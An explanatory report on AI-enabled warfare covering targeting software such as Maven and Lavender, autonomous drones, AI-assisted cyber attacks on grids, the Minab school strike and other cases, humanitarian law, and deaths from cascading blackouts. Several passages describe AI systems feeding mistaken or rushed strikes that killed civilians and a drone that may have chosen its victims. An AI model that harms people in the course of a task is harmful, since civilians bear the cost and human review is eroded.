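# Effects of AI-enabled warfare on civilian infrastructure and state institutions, and international response planning

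## What is AI-enabled warfare, and what can it damage?

AI-enabled warfare is armed conflict in which artificial intelligence finds or ranks targets, steers weapons, runs cyber operations or advises commanders. Armed forces have used AI in Ukraine, in Gaza and in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Less than two weeks into the Iran campaign, its American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. In remarks reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, while people still made the final decision on what to shoot.

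The definition is wide. It includes a war in which crews aim almost every shell by hand, if one side uses software to pick some of the targets. A country in an AI-enabled war can also lose its power stations to missile strikes that involved no AI. It is usually harder to determine whether AI contributed to particular damage than whether the war was AI-enabled.

### Four jobs for AI

Finding and ranking targets is the military use of AI that has drawn the most attention. The software for this is called an AI decision-support system. It gathers and analyses data and proposes targets or actions, which people then approve or reject. An army video on the *Operation Epic Fury* page of CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, shows a simple example. During an exercise in March 2026, soldiers of an American artillery brigade used a system from the Project Talon programme to analyse data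 from many sources in the command post and recommend targets. The Maven Smart System does similar work for the whole US military. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, shows how AI systems can come to propose a target. Airwars based it on technology that it says advanced militaries use today. Software that scans satellite images flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text. A program translates the text, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure. Another program has already scored the phone's owner from his contacts, posts and movements. He scores seven out of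 ten, the threshold at which the system classes a person as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Command then sends a drone to watch the building.

These are the early steps of the targeting cycle, which consists of collecting data, identifying a target, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. A person approves every important step in the story. But the translation may be wrong, the score may be based on innocent phone calls, and three minutes is not enough time to check either one.

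AI can also steer weapons. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 categories of Russian military equipment and carry out a strike after losing its GPS or radio signal, according to Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace think tank's website. That ability matters because jamming the radio link is a common defence against drones.

Only some of these drones are autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. (The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, works to protect the victims of war and promotes the law that covers them.) The weapon's sensors detect signals such as heat, shape or speed, and its software compares them with a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a military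 vehicle. By this definition, a drone that attacks a truck after its radio link fails is acting as an autonomous weapon if its software selected the truck, but not if an operator chose the truck before the link failed.

A weapon can be autonomous without using AI. Air-defence systems can select and hit incoming missiles on their own, and the ICRC notes that they generally do so with simple rule-based software. Conversely, a missile may use AI to navigate while a person chooses its target.

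Cyber operations in war are attacks on a computer, network or connected device through a data stream. In a hypothetical attack, an AI program might search an electricity company's network for a weak point, write the code to get in, and work its way towards the substation controls, with a human operator setting only the goal. The ICRC expects AI to increase the scale of such attacks and perhaps their severity. It says they could injure or kill people by disabling medical devices, deleting data or cutting off a hospital's electricity. In July 2026 an ICRC lawyer told a UN meeting that both states and non-state groups were increasingly using cyber capabilities in armed conflicts, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

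The last job, advising commanders, includes many tasks that resemble office work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines AI's potential use in two of them, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning an air force's flights for the coming days. The US military has planned its daily air missions on a 72-hour timetable for decades, and the report argues that AI could let it reconsider that timetable. The main obstacle is that much of the data sits in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets, where the software cannot reach it.

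AI that helps an army move shells faster and plan flights sooner can help sustain a bombardment for longer. It may therefore affect how much of a city survives, even though it doesn't choose targets.

### What such a war can damage

Critical infrastructure means the systems civilian life depends on, such as power, water, health care, communications and payments. State institutions are the offices, officials, courts, records and public services through which a state governs. The two overlap in cases such as Iran's state broadcaster, which is both an arm of the state and part of the country's communications. An Israeli air strike hit its headquarters in June 2025 and reportedly killed three people. UN investigators quoted on the UN humanitarian site ReliefWeb said the strike appeared to break the law of war.

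Much civilian infrastructure also serves the military. A substation may feed an air base and a maternity ward, and a data centre may hold an army's maps and a bank's accounts. Lawyers call these dual-use objects, and they often come up in arguments about what an attacker may hit.

An attack causes direct damage and reverberating effects, which are harms that follow from it indirectly. If a missile strikes that substation, the burnt transformers and the dead technician are direct damage. The reverberating effects follow when the water pumps stop, the hospital's generators run out of fuel, and people fall ill from drinking river water. When a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it, as the power cut here stops the pumps, engineers call this a cascading failure.

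The reverberating effects of an attack on infrastructure can do more harm than the strike itself. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) argues from the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan that the worst humanitarian consequences of such attacks came from the long disruption of connected services. She also describes how AI could limit this harm by modelling the power grid. Before an attack, planners could use the model to estimate how long a blackout would last, which districts would lose power and how the water supply would be affected. Without a model, they can only guess at the blackout's length.

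But the estimate is only as good as its data. People in a war zone improvise repairs, share generators and bring in food by informal routes, and hardly any of this appears in databases. A model that leaves it out can underestimate the harm from attacking what people actually rely on, and its precise-looking figures may discourage people from checking what it omits.

### The rules, and who responds

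International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits whom and what the parties to a conflict may attack, and how. Three of its rules matter most for infrastructure:

- **Distinction:** the parties must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
- **Proportionality:** a party must not launch an attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
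- **Precautions:** the parties must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking what a target is and choosing a weapon or an hour that does less harm.

The rules apply to AI as they do to any other means of fighting, and the ICRC stresses that people remain legally responsible for using force. The substation may be a military objective because it supplies the air base, so an attack on it could satisfy distinction. The attacker would still have to weigh the blackout at the hospital against the military gain, and consider whether cutting the line to the base would be enough. The details of the law and the disputes over it matter a great deal in practice, but almost all of them come from these three rules.

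When harm occurs, the first duty to help falls on national authorities, meaning the affected state's own hospitals, fire services, repair crews and local governments. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement works alongside them. It consists of the national societies, whose volunteers are often already there; a federation that links the societies; and the ICRC, which specialises in armed conflict and has offices in more than 90 countries.

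UN agencies bring in help on a larger scale. The World Food Programme delivers food, the World Health Organization supports health services, and UNICEF looks after children and handles much of the emergency water supply. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, coordinates the agencies but does not command them. It assesses needs, appeals to governments for money, tries to prevent gaps and duplication, and negotiates with the warring parties for access.

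The Security Council deals with the war itself. Its fifteen member states can demand a ceasefire, impose sanctions or send peacekeepers, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes the decision.

Aid organisations depend on a working state to issue visas, open ports, decide which water plant to repair first and keep the banks running so that they can pay local staff. Unlike an attack on a bridge, an attack on state institutions therefore weakens the body that is supposed to organise the repairs.

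### Did AI cause the damage?

In an AI-enabled war, AI may have made a given piece of damage possible, made it faster or cheaper to inflict, or been present in the same headquarters or even the same missile without changing the outcome. The counterfactual test is to ask what would have happened without the AI if everything else had stayed the same.

The clearest public case of the first kind occurred in 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that AI from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The attack killed two of the three men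 inside. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press.

Without the software, that attack would probably not have happened when it did, though someone might have noticed the vehicle a minute later. A person gave the order, so AI's role in making the strike possible does not shift responsibility from the commander to the program.

The best-known example of AI making warfare "faster or cheaper" comes from an American army corps. CSET reports that the corps showed 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. This figure doesn't show how the army would use the saved labor. It could strike the same targets with a hundredth of the analysts, which would leave the damage to a city unchanged. Or it could keep more of the analysts and strike many more targets. In that case, AI would have made part of the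 campaign's total damage possible, even though it only sped up the work on each target.

The answer can therefore differ between a single strike and a whole campaign, depending largely on what limited the attacker. An attacker short of missiles gains little from a longer target list, but one short of analysts may use it to carry out thousands more strikes, some of which may be mistakes.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, shows how hard the test is to apply. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial American military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible. President Trump said in June that he did not think they were.

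Many people immediately blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed it to human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years, and that human analysts had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. By their account, AI may have been in use but did not cause the mistake, and using it to compare old and new images might have revealed the change and saved the children.

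Then in July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings came from within the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A simple date check could have generated them without AI. AI's part in Minab remains unresolved, because Albergotti's sources did not settle why the officials were in such a hurry. If AI had set a pace that left no time for checking, it contributed to the deaths even though it never chose the school, but not if the hurry came from the plan for the first day of the war.

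Records could settle the question, but governments rarely release them. In mid-July the Pentagon still described its Minab investigation as ongoing, while more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account. Amnesty International wants the investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each step and to publish the result. Cooper praised AI without naming the systems. Shabibi points out that the number of American strikes assisted by Maven's algorithms is still classified. The Pentagon also never released the results of its second review of the Barisha attack.

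Some of this secrecy has a military reason, since an enemy who knows what a system looks for can try to fool it. Some of it also spares officials embarrassment or legal trouble, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive applies.

Even an investigator with full access to the files may be unable to reconstruct a decision made with a decision-support system. The system blends many sources of data, and a person then adds their own judgement, so the investigator would need a record of what the screen showed and how much weight the officer gave it. Geairon makes this point about legal liability, and it also applies to establishing cause. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, wants rules requiring states to keep AI targeting traceable and to disclose which functions they use and what harm results.

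Until such rules exist, outsiders work from leaks, memoirs and comparisons over time. Shabibi, for example, looked at civilian harm in Somalia around the time Maven arrived there in December 2017. Such a comparison can show that harm rose after AI came into use, but it cannot easily show that AI was the reason, because looser rules of engagement or a more intense air campaign in the same months would produce the same pattern. The result of the attribution test is therefore unknown for much of the damage in recent wars, which does not mean that AI played no part.

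## Does AI targeting make war more or less dangerous for civilians?

So far, AI targeting has probably made war more dangerous for civilians, mainly because armed forces have used it to strike more targets with fewer people checking each one. The evidence for this is thin. In the cases with the most public detail, people also loosened the rules or skipped checks, which makes the effect of the software hard to isolate. There is even less evidence that AI has saved civilians in any war, though there are good reasons to think it could.

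The number of mistaken strikes in a campaign depends on how many targets the attacker strikes, what share of the target files are wrong, and how many of those errors reviewers catch. AI can raise or lower each of these. Civilians also die in strikes that hit the intended target, and the number depends largely on how many civilian deaths the commander is willing to accept.

### What Maven does at each step

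The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project produced a software platform called the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes what the platform's users see.

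The targeting cycle starts with collecting data. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on a single map, and the version at Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Analysts used to assemble this material themselves, some of it from printouts at separate terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

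Computer-vision software scans the images and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. A person can then confirm or correct the label. Since late 2024, users have also had a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare reports that it could list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The Pentagon has since recruited other AI companies and barred Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

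Officers approve strikes on the same screen. When an officer selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one and orders the attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the information between them by hand.

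After the strike, drones and satellites film the result. According to Klare, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A wrong damage report could therefore quickly lead to a second attack on the same place.

None of these functions checks whether an old intelligence file is still accurate, which mattered a great deal at Minab.

The Pentagon has released some figures on how heavily its staff used Maven against Iran. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose 89% month on month, and that users at one point processed about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models work with, in a day. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what they were doing. The token total would include logistics work, such as drafting a fuel schedule, as well as building target lists.

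### How fast was the first day?

Reports on the opening of the Iran war often mention 900 strikes in 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds, but they differ on who carried them out. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) includes Israeli missiles in the 900. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets* (2026), citing The Washington Post, says the United States alone launched roughly 900 missiles.

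How the 900 strikes were counted matters for judging Maven. The Israeli air force said it hit 500 targets in its first wave, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, Israel Attack Iran; Trump Vows 'Massive, Ongoing' Air Campaign*. If the 900 strikes were a joint total, the American share may have been only about 400. If they were all American missiles, they probably hit fewer than 900 targets, because one target can take several missiles. The official American figure is easier to use because it counts targets. It puts the total at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average.

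CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it calculated that figure. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says American forces were working from a long-standing Central Command target list, so AI didn't find all those targets that day. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, as saying the attack followed "months and in some cases years" of planning. Maven's main contribution on the first day may have been to match known targets with available weapons and keep the strikes coordinated.

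The pace then fell to 300–500 targets a day. The whole 38-day campaign averaged about 340 a day, for a total of 13,000. As planners used up the old list, they presumably relied more on targets that Maven had helped to find, but the Pentagon has not said how many of those there were.

### How much checking does such a pace allow?

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets to check and 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. If the headquarters cuts the team to two people, they have about 1.4 minutes per target.

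Suppose 2% of the 1,000 files are out of date, such as one that describes a barracks that has since become a clinic. A review that catches 80% of these 20 errors misses 4, while one that catches 30% misses 14.

These numbers are only illustrative, since no armed force has published real figures. Reviewers probably catch more errors in 14 minutes than in one and a half, but extra time helps only if they have newer information to check the file against. A reviewer could spend an hour rereading a ten-year-old description of a barracks and still approve a strike on a building that is no longer one.

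The number of targets can matter more than the quality of the review. With the same 2% error rate and the weaker review, a campaign of 100 targets would produce between one and two mistaken strikes, fewer than the four that remain after a careful review of 1,000. An attacker that uses AI to strike ten times as many targets has to cut the rate of uncaught errors by nine tenths to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

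Some military goals would allow much less time for each decision than this example does. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions per hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision. Not every tactical decision is a strike, so the objective does not imply 1,000 attacks an hour.

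The reduction from 2,000 staff to 20 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which assessed an American corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. The larger figure is the staff of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that handled time-critical targets, which are targets that may soon move or disappear. The exercises show that a small team can keep up the pace, but not how many mistakes it would make in a real city with an enemy trying to deceive it.

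### How accurate is Maven?

In the most familiar accuracy figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank in various kinds of imagery 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. These figures come from an early 2024 Bloomberg article. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeats them and adds that Maven's score fell to 30% in snow. The figures are more than two and a half years old. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer score.

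Older figures vary even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began in December 2017, the first algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, which says the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Both accounts could be right, because image-recognition software often does well on scenes like those in its training data and badly on others.

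None of these figures measures how often strikes are mistaken. The 60% figure for Maven's identification of tanks reflects how often the software misses a tank, which loses the attacker a target, but not how often it labels something like a farmer's truck as a tank, which could kill the farmer. Even perfect accuracy at recognising buildings would not have helped at Minab, where the analysts needed to know what the building was for.

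### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156 after further investigation. The school had begun sending pupils home because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

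Investigators and officials have most consistently named an outdated target file as the cause. Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. In May, Klare reported a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its headline overstates them because the officials described AI as one of several causes.

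凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. It also reports that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

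If this account is right, the error had been in the files for years and AI did not create it. But AI may have removed a chance to catch it, because people left a check to software that, according to its maker, was not responsible for it. Without Maven, some of those staff might have looked for themselves, and could have found the error in a few minutes with a recent photograph.

They might also have missed it. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners working without AI located the wrong building and the military's databases failed to record the embassy's move.

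The September account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings from a target-development platform. If software was already flagging old intelligence for re-checking, the failure was that people did not act on the warnings. The two reports may concern different programs. The Pentagon has not published its review, which could clear this up, and the United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility. AI's contribution to the deaths at Minab is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

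### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single strike, while Shabibi's Somalia comparison covers a whole campaign, using Airwars records for the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

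Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. In the first period, each strike killed 0.39 civilians on average. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, or 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from the rise in the average number killed per strike, to 0.52.

Maven could have contributed to both changes. It was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle, and its early models were unreliable. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which gives little reason to think the military tested the software there with particular care.

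But the Trump administration had changed the rules shortly before Maven arrived. It designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase. The numbers are also small enough that a few very deadly strikes could change the average.

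The comparison is more useful for testing the claim that Maven protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven may still have made individual strikes safer while the looser rules more than cancelled the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

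### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the problem of volume more sharply. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Israel used AI to help identify potential targets in air strikes against Hamas. The Israeli military says its information systems are "merely tools for analysts".

The most detailed public account of AI targeting appeared in April 2024 in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender marked, mostly to confirm that the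 person was a man. They did so even though the army knew from a sample check that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 names would be wrong, and checking that the target is male would catch very few of these errors.

The officers also said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. Commanders chose that limit and could have applied it to a list drawn up by analysts, but such a list would almost certainly have been much shorter. A permissive limit does far more damage when software supplies tens of thousands of names, and the limit in turn made the program more dangerous.

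This evidence comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes their description of how it chose targets. No public record connects individual deaths to Lavender or the Gospel, so it is impossible to say how many of the civilians killed in Gaza would have survived without these programs.

### A drone without a reviewer

In Somalia, Gaza and Iran, a person was supposed to approve each strike. On 6 July 2026, a Russian autonomous drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. If the drone selected them itself, nobody could review that choice, and any checking had to happen before launch, when the crew decided where to send the drone and what its software would treat as a target.

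Calling the drone "autonomous" leaves open how much its software did. If an operator picked the target and the drone only kept tracking it despite jamming, it was not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. Investigators would need the drone's software or its recorded video to determine how it had classified the three people.

They would also need to know what the crew intended. A crew willing to kill civilians can do it with a piloted drone, so the three deaths alone don't show that autonomy made Zaporizhzhia more dangerous. Autonomy would add to the danger if it let Russia attack places where jamming had kept piloted drones away or launch more drones than it had pilots for, or if the software mistook civilians for soldiers more often than a pilot would.

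### Could AI protect civilians instead?

Supporters of military AI argue that it can identify targets better than people, make weapons more accurate and free up time for review. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that humans and machines both make mistakes, but that a good team of the two could "drastically reduce the errors". In the team he described, the machine processes the data quickly and the human supplies context and judgement about what is lawful.

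The argument about identification is strong in principle. Software can compare old and new images of every site on a target list, which no group of analysts has time to do by hand. If software flags the 100 most doubtful-looking files in the earlier example of two reviewers with 1,000 targets, and they review only those, they have 14.4 minutes per file instead of 1.4. If the flags include 18 of the 20 outdated records and the reviewers catch 80% of those, about 6 errors get through, compared with 14 before.

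Central Command seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that after Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could prevent a repeat of the mistake, but it could also encourage staff to ignore the 900 unflagged files. Some Central Command staff had reportedly already relied on Maven for such a check, which it did not perform. The benefit depends on whether people know what the software checks and how often it misses something.

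Identifying a target also takes more than detecting an object. The survivor says the men in the vehicle that Maven detected at Barisha were farm workers, although the American military rejects his claim. Better detection can put more civilians at risk if the military doesn't also have better knowledge of who is in the vehicle.

More accurate weapons help when the danger to civilians comes from stray missiles and drones. A drone that can still recognise a military truck after losing its radio link is less likely to crash into a nearby house. But accuracy does not help when the target file is wrong, and may make the result worse. At Minab, both missiles struck the school and its grounds, and the second hit an area where a group of pupils had taken shelter.

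As for review, CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no test of this. Cukor's figures do suggest that software could free up time for analysis. An analyst who spends 3% of a 12-hour shift on analysis has about 22 minutes for it. If software cut data gathering to half the shift, the same analyst would have six hours.

An armed force can also use the efficiency gain to cut staff. If the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell had spent 3% of their time on analysis, the share Cukor gave, they would have done as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. The 20 people in the exercises would do only a third of that, even if they did nothing but analysis. The comparison is rough because Cukor was not describing that cell, but it shows how a team can become far more efficient and still give each target less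 thought.

So far, armed forces seem to have preferred speed. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Speed could still protect civilians if it ended wars sooner, because a campaign that kills more people in its first week might kill fewer overall. The Iran war has not ended quickly. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, O'Connor reported, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

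One figure from Iran looks more favourable. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, according to Vision of Humanity. That is about 0.13 deaths for each of the 13,000 American targets, and including Israel's targets would lower the rate. In Somalia after Maven's arrival, the rate was 0.52 deaths per strike.

However, the counts may cover different weeks and omit many civilian deaths. The targets also differed. The American list in Iran included about 1,500 air-defence targets, many of which may have had few civilians nearby, while strikes in Somalia were mostly attempts to kill fighters who lived and travelled among civilians. A fairer test would compare similar targets in the same war, with and without AI. Even if AI halved the number of civilian deaths per strike, the total would rise if a campaign struck three times as many targets.

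## How does losing electricity cut off water, hospitals and food, and how many people die?

Counts of civilians killed per strike usually leave out people who die days or weeks later because the strike cut off their electricity. Most evidence on such deaths comes from peacetime. Blackouts lasting up to about a day caused roughly 90 extra deaths in New York in 2003 and 167 in Spain in 2025. Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without power for months in 2017, and the storm and outage together killed about 3,000 of its 3.3 million people. Claims that a year-long national blackout would kill nine out of ten Americans have much weaker support and go back to a congressional hearing at which a congressman described the plot of a novel.

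### The order in which services fail

When a city loses all its power, lifts, electric trains and traffic lights stop at once. The 2003 New York blackout led to 800 lift rescues, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. People who rely on oxygen machines or ventilators at home switch to batteries, if they have them. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of New York City households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

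Phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours. When these run out, residents can't call an ambulance, hospitals can't call in extra nurses, and the water company can't tell people to fill their bathtubs while the taps still run.

Tall buildings lose their water early because they need their own pumps. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how this happened in buildings of more than six floors in New York in 2003. Other homes have water until the city's tanks and raised reservoirs drain, which can take hours or days. As the pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes. People then need to boil their tap water, which they can't do on electric cookers.

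Hospital generators start within seconds and can run for as long as they have fuel. A hospital with three days' supply needs a delivery by the third day, which requires a depot that can still pump fuel and a driver who can still be contacted. The hospital also needs water. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, uses more than 100 litres of treated water per session. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that dialysis centres in Puerto Rico appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working phones after Hurricane Maria. A month after the hurricane, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back.

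Food and medicine spoil at different speeds without power. American food-safety advice is to throw out meat and milk after four hours in an unpowered fridge, while a full freezer stays cold for about two days. Card terminals and cash machines also stop, so a family with money in the bank may be unable to buy food that is still good. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, point out that aid agencies also can't give people cash when banking fails.

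Sewage backs up when the pumps that move it lose power. It can flood basements and low-lying streets or flow untreated into a river. How soon this happens depends on the slope of the land and on whether the taps still work, since people flush toilets less often without running water. The danger is greatest when people have started drinking from the same river.

The order in which services fail varies from city to city. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, distinguish failures that follow within 24 hours from those that take days or months. The slower failures leave time to act, for example by getting fuel to a hospital on the second day. Some failures also delay grid repairs, because crews need phones, fuel and spare parts.

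### How much service is lost?

A simple way to measure lost service is to multiply the number of people affected by the time each goes without it, which is the length of the outage minus the time that backup supplies last. If one million people lose their water supply for 72 hours and have 12 hours of stored water, each goes without for 60 hours, for a total of 60 million person-hours, or 2.5 million person-days.

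Storing 24 hours of water would cut the loss to 2 million person-days. Keeping the original 12-hour store but restoring the supply a day earlier would cut it to 1.5 million. The original store would prevent all of the loss in a 12-hour outage, but only 0.6% of it in an 84-day outage. The longer an outage lasts, the less backup supplies matter and the more fast repairs do.

The outage time in this calculation is how long the water is off, which can be longer than the power cut. If engineers need another day to refill the pipes and test the water, the loss in the example rises to 3.5 million person-days.

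The total number of person-days without water is also a poor guide to how many people will die. A million people without water for two and a half days and 25,000 people without it for 100 days both add up to 2.5 million person-days. Most of the million would survive on whatever they had to drink at home, but the 25,000 would die within days unless they found another source or someone brought them water.

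### What have studies of blackouts found?

Death certificates rarely mention power cuts, so researchers use data on earlier years and the weather to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. They subtract that estimate from the number who did die to get the excess mortality.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated excess deaths from the New York blackout of 14–15 August 2003, using data from 1987 to 2005. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, or about 90 excess deaths in total. A review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, lists possible reasons, including slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs in hot weather. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

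The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, in mild weather. The official toll was eight deaths, four of them from accidents with substitutes for mains power, such as generators and candles. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a statistical model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024. It estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for 98 of the 167, possibly because many of them depended on home nursing or lived in care homes. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of 147, but its range included zero.

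Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear evidence of excess deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway. In New York, the risk of death stayed elevated for the rest of the month.

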